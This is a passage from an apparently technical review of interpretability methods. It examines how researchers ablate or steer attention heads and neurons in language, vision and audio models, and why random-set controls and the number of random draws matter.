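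The random control is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Bair and colleagues ran it in only one of their six models, didn't match layers or norms, and don't say how many random sets they drew. If they used three, as for their other averages, the rank p-value could not be below 1/4. The evidence is the size of the gap, which is about six standard deviations on GSM8K.

### The most important head for mathematics isn't a mathematics head

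Removing L1H29 ruins performance on almost every task. It lowers the GSM8K score more than removing all five selected heads does, and L1H29 would be the best mathematics head in the model if heads were judged on GSM8K alone. Without L1H29, the model often repeats one sentence of its working on GSM8K, and on MBPP it writes a function to test for prime numbers whatever the question. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal heads and found them mostly in the first two layers, where most of Huang's copying heads are.

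They excluded these heads before measuring specificity. That makes sense for finding specialised heads, but it means the small effect on general benchmarks is partly due to the selection. The results show that Llama has some heads that matter mainly for mathematics, but they don't show that the heads that matter most for mathematics are specialised.

Even L1H29 would look highly specific to mathematics if GSM8K were compared only with finding rhymes. Removing the head left the model's rhyming score almost unchanged (+0.8 points), which gives a contrast of 78 points between the two tasks.

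A coding task would be a better comparison for the five selected heads because, like GSM8K, it requires a long and exact answer. But the detailed results omit how removing the mathematics heads affects coding and how removing the coding heads affects mathematics. The two selected sets in Llama-3.1-8B have no heads in common, which is encouraging, but heads outside the coding set could still matter for coding.

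Averaging several off-target tasks can also hide damage to one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the heads selected for rhyming lowered the average of the general benchmarks by 3.6 points. Most of the drop came from HellaSwag, which fell from 80.4% to 70.5%, while MMLU fell by only 1.3 points.

### Style heads and a test that misses incoherent text

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) measured whether the model still writes sensibly. They looked for heads that give replies a persona, such as humorous, evil or defeatist. For each head, they took the difference between its average output under persona instructions and under neutral ones, and measured how closely its direction matched that of the same difference for the whole layer. In each of the two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in one layer stood out, and they were the same three for most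 personas.

They then instructed the models to adopt a persona and zeroed high-scoring heads in several layers, one after another. GPT-4.1-mini rated the replies for persona and coherence. The persona ratings dropped sharply in both models, while coherence and MMLU stayed stable. In Qwen, zeroing random heads didn't reduce the persona ratings, and coherence and MMLU again stayed stable. The stable scores therefore show that removing the style heads isn't generally destructive, but only the persona ratings distinguish these heads from random ones.

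MMLU adds little to this evidence. In a separate experiment, Izawa and colleagues added steering vectors to the residual stream and increased their strength until the text became incoherent. One reply about recycling ended mostly in repetitions of the word "like" and scored 0.3 out of 100 for coherence. Yet for every persona except hallucination, MMLU scores changed by no more than half a percent, even at strengths where coherence had collapsed. Answering a multiple-choice question doesn't require the model to write a coherent paragraph. Bair and colleagues used benchmarks of this kind for their general average, so that average could also miss damage to longer writing.

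The most relevant off-target task is following instructions, because the personas came from instructions. If the edit stopped the model from following instructions, the persona would disappear even if the heads had nothing to do with style. Izawa and colleagues tested this with IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark. Llama's score held up throughout. For Qwen, they report that the score held up when they removed the heads in the first two layers on their list, which suggests that it fell when they removed more. A closer test would replace the persona instruction with one unrelated to style, such as a request to answer only in French, and check whether the edited model still follows it.

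### Testing neurons and tasks in both directions

If rescaling hurts the target task more than a single off-target task, the target task may just be easier to disrupt. Testing in both directions can rule this out. Suppose a researcher selects one set of neurons for task A and another for task B, then measures how rescaling each set affects both tasks. If the harm depended only on how disruptive a set is and how fragile a task is, both sets would hurt the more fragile task more. If each set instead hurts its own task more, fragility can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning, called double dissociation, when one patient loses language but can still calculate and another shows the reverse.

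Han and colleagues applied this approach to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of the feed-forward neurons that supported the right answer, and edited them while the model did a different task. This lowered accuracy by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks were in the same domain, and by 2.5 when they were in different domains.

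Their main edit is harsher than rescaling. It replaces each neuron's activation with its value on a twin question that has a different answer, which pushes the model towards that wrong answer. They also zeroed the neurons (α = 0) in Qwen2.5-32B. The table shows the resulting drops in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
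|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Formal reasoning | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning | 3.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Social reasoning | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For formal reasoning, the replacement edit had lowered the score by 32.9 points in the same model, so most of that drop came from the misleading values. But the pattern still holds in every domain when the neurons are zeroed instead. The first two columns use the same neurons, so the difference between them can't be explained by a set of neurons that disrupts all tasks. Fragile tasks can't explain the difference between the first and third columns, because both use the same tasks. The other domains' neurons are also a stronger control than random neurons, because they went through the same selection.

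Social reasoning is the weakest case. Zeroing its neurons lowers performance on social reasoning tasks by only 0.7 points more than zeroing other domains' neurons does, and neither comparison was significant in the main analysis across all six models (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

Some of the neurons assigned to a domain may also be specific to a kind of answer or layout rather than a kind of reasoning. Arithmetic tasks all have numbers as answers, and most of the physical tasks use one template with two worked examples. Han and colleagues showed that similar wording doesn't fully explain which tasks share neurons, but they did not repeat that check for the effects of the edits.

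Their results also show that a difference and a ratio can rank edits in opposite orders. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the activations of the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 outside it. With the top 5%, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6. The difference almost doubled, from 13.8 to 26.4 points, while the ratio fell from 13 to 2.6. The 5% edit would look more specific if judged by the difference alone, even though it did much more damage outside the domain.

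### Choosing the off-target tasks

Han and colleagues controlled for difficulty more carefully than most, keeping only tasks on which a model got at least 60% of the question pairs right. Average accuracy in the four domains ranged from 81% to 85%. This avoids the problem with GPT-2 small's arithmetic, but equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity. A model can get 85% on two tasks but favor the correct answers by a wide probability margin on one and a narrow margin on the other. A small disturbance would then change many more answers on the second task. Editing random components and measuring the drop on each task compares their sensitivity more directly, as the random-head edits did for GSM8K.

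If random edits do nothing to an off-target task, the researcher still has to show that some edit of that size can hurt it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) includes this check. Removing heads selected for a "novelty" attention pattern did less harm than removing the median random set on seven tasks, and its effect on ordinary prose was within the random range. But removing the heads that mattered most for each task hurt that task sharply. The tasks could therefore show damage, which makes the lack of damage from removing the novelty heads much more convincing.

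At least one off-target task should have the same format as the target but different content. In Llama-3.2-3B, Bair and colleagues found a head whose removal lowered accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 64.5% to 23.4%, about chance for four options. Accuracy also fell by 36.7 points on MMLU, and by 20.3 and 15.1 points on questions about hazardous chemistry and cybersecurity, so the head seems to matter for answering a certain kind of multiple-choice question, whatever the subject. GSM8K and HellaSwag each fell by less than two points, and with only those two comparisons the head would look specific to biology.

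Closely related tasks are harder to interpret because they may depend on the same components. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for sets of heads whose disruption makes a model's answers resemble those of people with two language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Across 13 pairs of sets, the Broca's and Wernicke's sets shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance. If an edit aimed at one of these impairments also produced the other, the heads could still be specific to language. Testing that would require a more distant task, such as arithmetic in a model that can do it.

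## Visual heads: random heads steer the model as well as the selected ones

Most of the edits so far changed the size of a component's output. In models that take images as well as text, researchers often change which parts of the input an attention head attends to, and two studies of the same model disagree about whether this works better on selected heads than on random ones. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, reported that 100 selected heads control which part of a picture the model describes. Kadir and Sonntag (2026) compared twelve selected sets of heads with many random sets and found that none of the selected sets steered the model better than the random ones.

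### Editing attention scores

These models cut a picture into patches and turn them into tokens, so a head can attend to part of a picture as it would to a word. The head computes a score zⱼ for each token j and converts the scores into attention weights:

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ).

Adding a constant β to one token's score zⱼ multiplies exp(zⱼ) by exp(β). This resembles rescaling by α = exp(β), but it acts before the division that makes the attention weights sum to one. The edit therefore changes each token's share of the head's weighted average rather than multiplying the head's output, although the output's length can still change if the tokens have vectors of different lengths.

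To steer a head towards a region of the picture, both studies add β to the scores of the image tokens in that region, subtract β from the scores of all other image tokens, and leave the scores of text tokens unchanged. Subtracting β from the scores of all image tokens masks the picture from the head. Both studies use β = 10,000 for their main results. At that strength, a steered head attends only to the chosen region, so it no longer attends to the text either.

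### The gaze heads

Gandikota and Bau studied Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. They showed it strips of six comic panels and asked about one panel at a time. A head's gaze score is the attention from the last token of the prompt to the panel being asked about, averaged over the six questions. They selected the 100 heads with the highest scores.

They then asked for the main event of the whole strip and steered the selected heads towards each panel in turn. They used another language model to identify the panel that each answer matched best. This was the target panel in 83.1% of 3,000 trials, against 16.7% by chance. Steering 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35 gave 14.6%, and steering every head gave 0.9%, because the model stopped producing sensible text. Kadir and Sonntag, who examined the released code, report that the random figure comes from a single draw.

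### Twelve selected sets and two scores

Kadir and Sonntag used the same model. They pointed out that a score like this depends on three choices, and they tried every combination:

- whether the question identifies a panel by its position or by an object in it ("Find the truck");
- whether to read the attention of the last prompt token, the words of the question, or the generated answer;
- whether the panels are comics or photographs.

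This gave twelve sets of 100 heads. Gandikota and Bau's own method uses position questions, the last token and comics. When Kadir and Sonntag changed only the tokens whose attention they read, a median of 49 of the 100 heads stayed the same. Changing only the type of question kept 55, and changing only the pictures kept 84. Two random halves of the same data gave sets with 96 to 99 heads in common, so sampling noise explains little of these differences.

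They gave every set two tests. For steering, the model sees a grid of four photographs and chooses among four lettered answers, each belonging to one photograph. If c is the correct answer and d a wrong one, then

steering score = P(c | heads steered to c's photograph) − P(c | heads steered to d's photograph).

A score near 1 means the answer follows the heads, a score of zero means the direction makes no difference, and a negative score means steering pushes the model away from the target. Harm that is equal in both directions cancels out.

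For masking, the model sees one photograph and chooses among four answers. Kadir and Sonntag hide the picture from the heads and measure the drop in the correct answer's probability. They repeat this with an unrelated photograph that shows none of the four answers:

masking score = drop with the matching photograph − drop with the unrelated photograph.

A positive score suggests that the model needs these heads to recognise what is in the picture. The table gives both scores, with rank p-values against layer-matched random sets in brackets.

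| Question and tokens used for selection | Steering, comics | Steering, photographs | Masking, comics | Masking, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.003 (0.43) | 0.159 (0.38) | −0.009 (1.00) | −0.002 (0.86) |
| Position, question words | 0.139 (0.33) | 0.169 (0.24) | 0.043 (0.048) | 0.036 (0.048) |
| Position, answer | 0.033 (0.24) | 0.073 (0.43) | 0.017 (0.048) | 0.038 (0.048) |
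| Object, last token | −0.303 (1.00) | −0.132 (0.81) | 0.002 (0.38) | −0.002 (0.76) |
| Object, question words | 0.173 (0.14) | 0.148 (0.43) | 0.116 (0.004) | 0.126 (0.004) |
| Object, answer | 0.078 (0.62) | 0.102 (0.43) | 0.030 (0.048) | 0.010 (0.095) |

### Steering: inside the random range

No selected set steered significantly better than its 20 random sets. The twelve p-values averaged 0.46, about what randomly chosen sets would give, and the lowest was 0.14. On a second grid, where all four answers were correct and the heads only had to shift the model's choice among them, comparing each selected set with 100 random sets gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.99.

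Random sets of heads often steered the model strongly, in either direction. Individual layer-matched draws scored from −0.34 to +0.84, so the same selected set could look powerful or useless depending on which draw it was compared with.

This spread also limits what the null result can show. For the set selected with object questions, question words and photographs, the random sets averaged 0.147, compared with 0.148 for the selected set. The published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 across the random sets, so the test would have missed an advantage of 0.1 or 0.2. It would have detected nearly full control of the answer, which the 83% success rate on the comics suggests.

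Kadir and Sonntag also ran a stricter control, drawing random heads from the same layer and the same fifth of all heads ranked by attention to the image. Four of the twelve selected sets, all chosen with position questions, steered better than all 20 of these draws. Fewer than one would be expected to do so by chance. The selected sets overlap heavily, so these four results are not independent, and none would remain significant after correcting for twelve tests. Still, they are a reason not to conclude that selecting heads makes no difference to steering.

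Kadir and Sonntag also ran a broader set of 14 pointing tasks, most of them built from existing benchmarks. They excluded three whose construction gave away answers. On the other eleven, 20 heads selected by the Gaze Heads method had a steering score of 0.139, and 20 random heads from the same layers scored 0.102, or 73% as much. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.025 to 0.049, excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation among the questions. The random score again comes from a single draw of heads, and another draw might have scored 20% or 120% as much as the selected heads.

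On the same tasks in eight other models, the selected heads scored higher than the one random draw tested in each model. If selected heads were no better than random ones and the models were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 256. The random draws barely steered these models towards the target, with scores from −0.080 to 0.003. The selected heads scored up to 0.161, but had almost no effect in two of the models. The finding that random heads steer as well as selected ones therefore applies mainly to Qwen3-VL-8B.

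### Masking: two sets far outside it

The masking results are much clearer. All four sets selected from the attention of the question words scored higher than every random draw, while none of the four last-token sets did. Kadir and Sonntag made 250 random draws for each of the two sets that combined question words with object questions, and the selected heads scored 17 and 19 standard deviations above the random average.

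Masking either set had a moderate effect, lowering the probability of the correct answer from 99.5% to about 88%. The number of standard deviations is so large because masking random heads did almost nothing. On the second grid, two last-token sets beat all 100 of their random draws with scores of only 0.004 and 0.001.

Layer-matched random heads may be too easy a comparison because they attend less to the image. The selected heads gave it 17 to 24% of their attention on average and the random heads 4 to 6%, so masking removed more from the selected heads. Kadir and Sonntag controlled for this difference with attention-matched draws, and the question-word sets beat all of those too. They also masked the 100 heads that attend most to images, which scored −0.002.

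However, they measured attention to the image at the last token of unrelated prompts, whereas the effect arises at the question and answer options. Masking the image only from those tokens gave a score of 0.140, slightly more than masking it everywhere (0.126), while masking it only from the last token gave 0.000. A closer control would match heads on how much the question words attend to the image.

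Kadir and Sonntag also tested for general damage. The unrelated photograph is of little use for this because the probability of the correct answer is already at chance (22%) and can't fall consistently, much like GPT-2 small's score on arithmetic. They therefore replaced it with a question that the model could answer from text alone. The selected set still scored 0.112, while the sets intended to cause general damage scored at most 0.010. Hiding the text from the general-damage sets lowered the probability of the correct answer by 0.23 to 0.78 in all but one case, so most of them can do serious harm. But hiding the picture is a different edit, and it may not disturb the model at all if the heads barely attend to the picture.

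The second grid provides the best evidence against general damage. It compares hiding the relevant one of four photographs from the heads with hiding another, so both edits remove a region of the same size from the same heads. Hiding the relevant photograph lowered the correct answer's probability by 0.18 to 0.38 more than hiding another did for the sets selected from question words or answers, and by at most 0.007 more for the last-token sets. Greying out the photograph for the whole model gave a difference of 0.716, so the question-word and answer sets account for a quarter to a half of that difference.

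### How the model can need heads that are no better for steering

Masking removes a head's normal attention to the image, whereas steering at β = 10,000 forces the head to attend to one region, whether or not it normally would. If a random head gives 5% of its attention to the image, masking removes only that 5%, but steering redirects nearly all of the head's attention. Steering therefore changes random heads much more than masking does.

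A hundred heads forced to attend to the same photograph may write enough information about it into the residual stream to influence the answer, even if they usually attend to text. The selected heads can supply most of the image information in normal operation and still have no advantage when the researcher forces every head to attend to the image. Wang and Veitch similarly found that random heads steered truthfulness about as well as selected ones once the edit could make them output whatever was needed.

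Masking heads that a model uses may also have little effect, because the model may have another route to the same information. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed the same model a row of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a particular shape. They identified 32 gaze heads by their effect on the answer. When they hid the picture from these heads at the token just before the answer, the model still gave the right letter in 88.2% of cases, because it had also read the letter at tokens between the shape's name and the answer. Blocking both routes reduced accuracy to 2.6%. A backup route would explain why Kadir and Sonntag found that masking the last-token sets made no difference.

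### What the very large β may contribute

Suppose a selected head gives 20% of its attention to a picture and a random head gives 5%, which are roughly the averages for each group. Both spread that attention evenly over four photographs. The formula gives the following shares of attention on the target photograph.

| Attention to the whole picture before the edit | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 | β = 10,000 |
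|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 21% | 99.7% | 100% |

By β = 10 the two heads attend to the same thing, so the edit has removed the difference the researcher selected them for. It has also stopped both heads from attending to the question and the lettered options.

A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag fits this account. At β = 3, the set selected with object questions, question words and comics had a steering score of 0.869, while its five random sets scored between −0.279 and 0.029. The corresponding set for photographs scored 0.789, also above all five of its random sets. At β = 10, the two selected sets fell to 0.317 and 0.396, within or close to the range of the random sets. A rank test with only five random sets can't give a low p-value, but the gaps at β = 3 are hard to attribute to an unlucky draw.

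The comparison at β = 3 is also flawed because the selected heads are changed more than the random ones. The table shows that the same β puts 55% of the selected head's attention on the target, but only 21% of the random head's. Floro and Benedetto's knockout of cultural heads had the same problem. One remedy would be to choose β separately for each head, so that selected and random heads all end up with, say, half their attention on the target.

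In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) avoided part of this problem when studying how Qwen3-VL-8B finds the same object or point in two images. Zhang selected 32 heads that let the second image's tokens attend to the first, then spread that attention evenly over the first image without changing its total. Accuracy fell by 17.2 percentage points on matching drawn shapes and by 32.2 on matching points in photographs of the same scene. None of the ten random sets of heads or the three sets matched on attention lowered accuracy by more than 3.6 points.

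In Zhang's experiments, completely blocking the attention lowered accuracy on the shapes by 17.4 points, almost the same amount as spreading it evenly, but it also pushed the length of the residual stream out of its normal range in 49% of cases. When Zhang counted only cases within the normal range, blocking lowered accuracy by just 3.1 points, while spreading the attention evenly still lowered it by 18.0. Steering with β = 10,000 is at least as drastic as blocking, so some of the erratic effects of random heads may come from activations unlike those the later layers received in training.

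### How far the two studies conflict

The large β can't be the whole explanation, because Gandikota and Bau found a wide gap between selected and random heads at the same strength. Of the five values of β they tested, the lowest was β = 1, where the selected heads steered the answer in 33.2% of trials and random heads in 4.5%. At β = 10, the rates were 79.8% and 13.8%. Between β = 10 and β = 10,000, the selected heads stayed between 76.8% and 83.1%, and the random heads never exceeded 15.2%. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, also found that selected heads steered audio models better than random ones under the same edit.

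Kadir and Sonntag describe Gandikota and Bau's judge as having to pick a panel every time, but its published instructions let it mark an answer as junk, which counted as a miss. An answer almost identical to the one the model gave without steering also counted as a miss. Gandikota and Bau also found that the selected heads beat random heads by at least 50 points on each of five wordings of the question. On ordinary photographs, the selected heads made the model name the target object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

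They also compared the gaze heads with heads that two earlier methods select for attending to images. Sets of 100 heads from these methods steered the answer in 69.0% and 60.2% of trials. In this harder comparison, the gaze heads' lead shrinks from 68 points over random heads to 14.

The single random draw is still a weakness. When Gandikota and Bau drew random heads from the half of the model's heads with the lowest gaze scores, without restricting them to layers 20 to 35, the success rate rose from 14.6% to 38.6%. That is far below 83.1%, but the choice of random heads therefore matters on their task as well.

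The follow-up study by Gandikota and colleagues steered without a large β by copying the heads' queries, the vectors that determine what a head looks for, from a run in which the question was about a different panel. Copying queries into the 100 original gaze heads moved the answer to that panel in 64.2% of cases, compared with about 2% at most for random heads. Every head keeps its usual strength of attention in this test, so the result is good evidence that the gaze heads normally carry the choice of panel. It doesn't show that other heads would fail to move the answer if forced to look at that panel, because swapping queries barely changes a random head whose query hardly depends on the question.

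Differences in the task may explain much of the remaining conflict. Gandikota and Bau steered the heads while the model wrote a short description in response to an open question about a strip, so it could describe any panel. Kadir and Sonntag measured the probabilities of four letters after a single forward pass. To choose a letter, the model must recognise the photograph and find the matching option in the text, which the steered heads can no longer attend to. Stopping any 100 heads from attending to the options could change the probabilities unpredictably. Kadir and Sonntag also selected heads using rows of six panels but tested them on square grids.

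The direct test would repeat the original comic experiment, with its free-text answers and judge, on a few hundred layer-matched random sets. Until somebody does this, the 83.1% has no proper control distribution, and Kadir and Sonntag's null result doesn't supply one.

### A protocol for reporting visual heads

Kadir and Sonntag recommend that researchers state the question, tokens and pictures they used to select heads, since changing these can replace half of the set. They also recommend comparing each set's effect with those of many random sets matched on layer and attention to the image, and reporting where it ranks. They advise researchers who claim that a model needs certain heads to apply the same mask to sets chosen to cause general damage, and advise everyone to repeat the test with larger and smaller sets.

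They also recommend checking that the test questions require the picture, because questions the model can answer without it can't be used to measure how much a head matters for reading pictures. On their grids built from MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical diagrams, the model scored 85% with a blank grey image and 82.5% with the real one. In another benchmark, the answer was "1" about 80% of the time.

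The list leaves out the strength of the edit, although in their pilot the selected sets were distinguishable from random sets at β = 3 but not at β = 10,000. A full report would give results for both the selected and random sets at several values of β.

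## Speaker-tracking heads and the spread among random draws

Kadir and Sonntag's visual heads looked powerful or useless depending on which random set they were compared with. Das had the same problem with heads that track speakers in audio models, and published the scores of nearly all the random sets, which show how much a conclusion can depend on the draw.

### Redirecting a description to another speaker

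Das tested three audio language models (Qwen2-Audio, Ultravox and SALMONN) on recordings in which six people speak for five seconds each, asking the models to describe what one of the speakers talks about. The models have 1,024 to 1,600 attention heads each. Das asked about each speaker in turn and measured how much attention each head gave, from the last token of the prompt, to each speaker's part of the recording. A head scored highly if most of its attention to the audio went to the speaker in the question, even if it gave the audio little attention overall. Das selected the hundred highest-scoring heads.

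Das steered these heads towards one speaker with the edit from *Gaze Heads*, at the same strength of 10,000. The models then described the chosen speaker in 98.3% of 300 trials for Qwen2-Audio, 99.0% for Ultravox and 90.7% for SALMONN. Without the edit, they did so in 6 to 16% of trials. A program identified the speaker by comparing each description with the transcripts, and counted a description that matched no speaker as a miss.

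Besides layer-matched random sets, Das used band-matched ones. These also excluded the selected heads and came from the same range of layers, but didn't match the number of heads in each layer. In Ultravox, two band-matched sets of 100 heads scored 45.3% and 52.7%. Ten layer-matched sets averaged 25.0%, and only two of them scored higher than the band-matched sets. The layer-matched heads were on average about three layers later in the model, which may explain the difference. It could also be chance, since both band-matched sets would rank in the top four of the twelve 9% of the time if the two methods were equivalent.

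The main result holds under either control, since the best random set reached 66.3% and the selected heads 99.0%. The choice of control matters more for a weaker claim. Das also ranked heads by the total attention they give to the segment in question, as Gandikota and Bau had. In Ultravox, the top hundred heads on this ranking scored 1.7%, which looks far worse than the random score of 45.3%. Das first described the result as worse than random, then withdrew that description because two of the ten layer-matched sets had scored as badly. Those ten sets were themselves a poor comparison, because their heads came from much later layers than the top hundred.

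### Five draws of the same control

Each audio model is built on a text-only language model. Das ranked the heads of that text model (for Qwen2-Audio, a close relative) on a written version of the task, and found that 66 to 74 of its top hundred were in the same positions as heads in the audio model's top hundred. Das then split the selected hundred into those also in the text model's top hundred and the rest, and steered each part separately. For each part, Das also drew five layer-matched sets from outside the hundred. The table gives success rates over 120 trials.

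| Model | Part of the selected hundred | Heads | Selected heads | Five random sets, in order of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | Shared with the text model | 66 | 97.5% | 7.5, 10.0, 16.7, 18.3, 23.3% |
| Ultravox | Shared with the text model | 71 | 95.0% | 15.0, 20.0, 20.8, 21.7, 40.8% |
| SALMONN | Shared with the text model | 74 | 77.5% | 6.7, 6.7, 19.2, 24.2, 45.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Not shared | 34 | 27.5% | 13.3, 14.2, 15.0, 15.8, 15.8% |
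| Ultravox | Not shared | 29 | 38.3% | 0.8, 15.8, 32.5, 38.3, 65.0% |
| SALMONN | Not shared | 26 | 59.2% | 3.3, 3.3, 8.3, 30.8, 38.3% |

The five random sets of 29 heads in Ultravox scored from 0.8% to 65.0%, although Das built them all in the same way. The selected heads would look 27 points worse than random if compared only with the highest-scoring set, and 38 points better if compared only with the lowest. Two of the five random sets did at least as well as the selected heads, so the rank p-value is 3/6, or 0.5.

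In Qwen2-Audio, the five sets of 34 heads all scored between 13.3% and 15.8%, probably because steering them hardly changed the description. The prompt appears to be the same whichever speaker is the target. If so, an edit with no effect would produce the same description for all six targets and be right for at most one, or 16.7%.

Larger sets don't reliably reduce the spread. Going from 29 to 71 heads in Ultravox narrowed the range from 64 points to 26, but going from 34 to 66 in Qwen2-Audio widened it from 3 points to 16. Das offers no explanation, but the larger sets in Qwen2-Audio may be big enough to start affecting the answer in different ways. Matching layers doesn't reliably help either. Kadir and Sonntag also drew visual heads from any layer, and the steering scores ranged from −0.36 to 0.77, about as widely as for layer-matched sets.

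### Why resampling the test items misses this

Researchers often compute a confidence interval for a difference by resampling the test questions thousands of times and recomputing the difference each time. Every repetition uses the same random heads, so the interval can't show how another random set would have performed.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained by reinforcement learning, deals with a similar problem by separating the variation between training runs from the variation between test maps. For B random sets of heads tested on the same n items, the same kind of model gives the variance of the average control score as

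σ²(sets)/B + σ²(items)/n + σ²(sets × items)/(Bn).

The first term comes from differences between the sets, and the second from differences in how hard the items are. The third covers sets that do unusually well or badly on particular items, along with any remaining noise. Adding items shrinks the second and third terms, but only adding sets shrinks the first.

The scores of the five sets of 29 heads in Ultravox have a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With 120 independent trials, the sampling error of each score would be about 4 points, and removing it would still leave a standard deviation of about 24. Huang found that the effects of the copying heads in GPT-2 small ranked almost identically on two separate halves of the examples (a rank correlation of 0.974), so there too, new examples of the same kind would have mattered much less than a new draw of heads.

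Das therefore gives intervals only for differences between two fixed sets of heads. The test items still matter, though. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's effect varies greatly from one input to another, and that small changes to the data can lead to very different components being selected. More random draws would not reveal this instability.

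### Large swings after removing random heads

Das looked for earlier measurements of the spread between random sets and found none, but Xu (2026) had published one a few months before in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu gave models sequences of random tokens in which token A is followed by token B and A later appears again, so the model should predict B. Xu selected heads that attend from the second A to B, then compared zeroing them with zeroing layer-matched random heads. After using one random set, Xu drew eight more. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 sequences.

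| Model | Unedited | First random set | Mean of eight more | Range of eight more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75 to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85 to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65 to 28.30% |

Xu concludes that one draw was representative in OLMo, where the scores differ by no more than about one point. But the unedited model gets only about 20 of the 2,000 sequences right, so its accuracy could not fall much, and the highest-scoring random set nearly doubled it.

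In Pythia, zeroing the first random set raised accuracy ninefold, and Xu couldn't find the reason after several follow-up edits. Zeroing another set lowered accuracy to 0.65%, close to the zero Xu got by removing the selected heads. Depending on the draw, a researcher could have concluded that removing random heads greatly raises accuracy or that it does nearly as much harm as removing the selected ones.

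Xu advises that one draw is enough if its effect is small and in the expected direction, but that at least five are needed if the effect is large or surprising. This rule works only if the first draw shows the problem. One of the 29-head sets in Ultravox scored 15.8%, close to chance, and a researcher who drew only that set would have had no reason to expect another to score 65.0%.

One case in Xu's main comparison needed more random draws. In OLMoE, zeroing four selected heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but zeroing one random set from the same layers also lowered it, to 1.3%. Xu suggests that those layers contain many heads with a related role. The eight extra draws don't test this, because Xu made them for a set of heads selected with a looser threshold, where no random set scored below 3.85%.

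### How many draws to make

According to Das, one draw is enough when the effect is about ten times as large as the spread between draws. But a researcher can't estimate the spread from one draw, and so can rely on a single draw only if somebody has already measured the spread for the same model, task, edit and number of heads.

The next table shows the effect of taking more draws. If all draws come from the same distribution, a new draw is equally likely to take any rank among them, so it falls outside the range of the first B draws with probability 2/(B + 1). The last column assumes a standard deviation of 24 points, as for the 29-head sets in Ultravox.

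| Draws | Lowest possible rank p-value | Chance that the next draw is outside the range so far | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100% | 24 points |
| 5 | 0.17 | 33% | 11 points |
| 20 | 0.048 | 10% | 5 points |
| 100 | 0.010 | 2% | 2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 1 point |

Five draws are a sensible start. If all five score far below the selected set, as they do for the Qwen2-Audio heads shared with the text model, reporting the five scores is probably enough. A claim of statistical significance needs at least 20 draws. A few hundred would be better when the selected set scores near the edge of the random range or when a study tests several sets.

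Das's most striking claim about Ultravox could have used more control sets. Steering the text model's top hundred heads, chosen without any audio, succeeded in 85.0% of trials, and the only control was one band-matched set, which succeeded in 45.0%. This 40-point gap is smaller than the range of success rates across the ten layer-matched sets described above, though none of those sets reached 85.0%.

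Using more draws doesn't have to require more computing time. Testing 20 sets on 120 trials each takes as many runs as testing one set on 2,400, and with a spread like Ultravox's it gives a much better estimate of what random heads do.

Ranking the selected set among the random draws is also safer than counting standard deviations. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer with 16 heads that classifies sprays of particles from physics experiments. Keeping six selected heads and masking the other ten gave an AUROC of 0.953, against an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. The gap is only two thirds of a standard deviation because some random sets did very badly, but only eight of the 200 did as well as the selected heads, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. With five random draws, there would have been an 82% chance that none did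 as well.

There are 8,008 ways to choose six heads from 16. A p-value can therefore be significant even if about 320 other sets (4%) perform as well as the selected one.

### Draws from inside the selected hundred

The heads shared with the text model steer better than random sets drawn from outside the selected hundred, but this comparison can't show that they work because they are shared. To test that, Das drew three random sets of the same size from inside the hundred.

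| Model | Shared heads | Average of three random sets from the selected hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 97.5% | 93.6% |
| Ultravox | 95.0% | 91.7% |
| SALMONN | 77.5% | 86.4% |

Random subsets containing about two thirds to three quarters of the hundred heads therefore work nearly as well as the shared heads, and better in SALMONN. Some of this similarity is unavoidable because the random subsets overlap with the shared heads. When 71 of 100 heads are shared, any draw of 71 must include at least 42 of them, and about 70% of the heads in Das's draws were shared.

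In Qwen2-Audio, the heads that are not shared scored 27.5%, lower than all three random sets of 34 from the hundred (35.8%, 68.3% and 89.2%). This is what we would expect if being shared matters, but a set no different from the others would still score lowest of the four a quarter of the time. In the other two models, the differences are small and go in opposite directions.

This redundancy has limits. On the recordings used for selection, Ultravox's top 100 heads scored 98.3%, its top 50 69.2% and its top 25 28.3%. The ranking also doesn't find the best half. On held-out recordings, Das got 85.0% by dropping the 50 heads that attend most to the audio, compared with 64.3% for the 50 ranked highest.

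### A second set with the same effect

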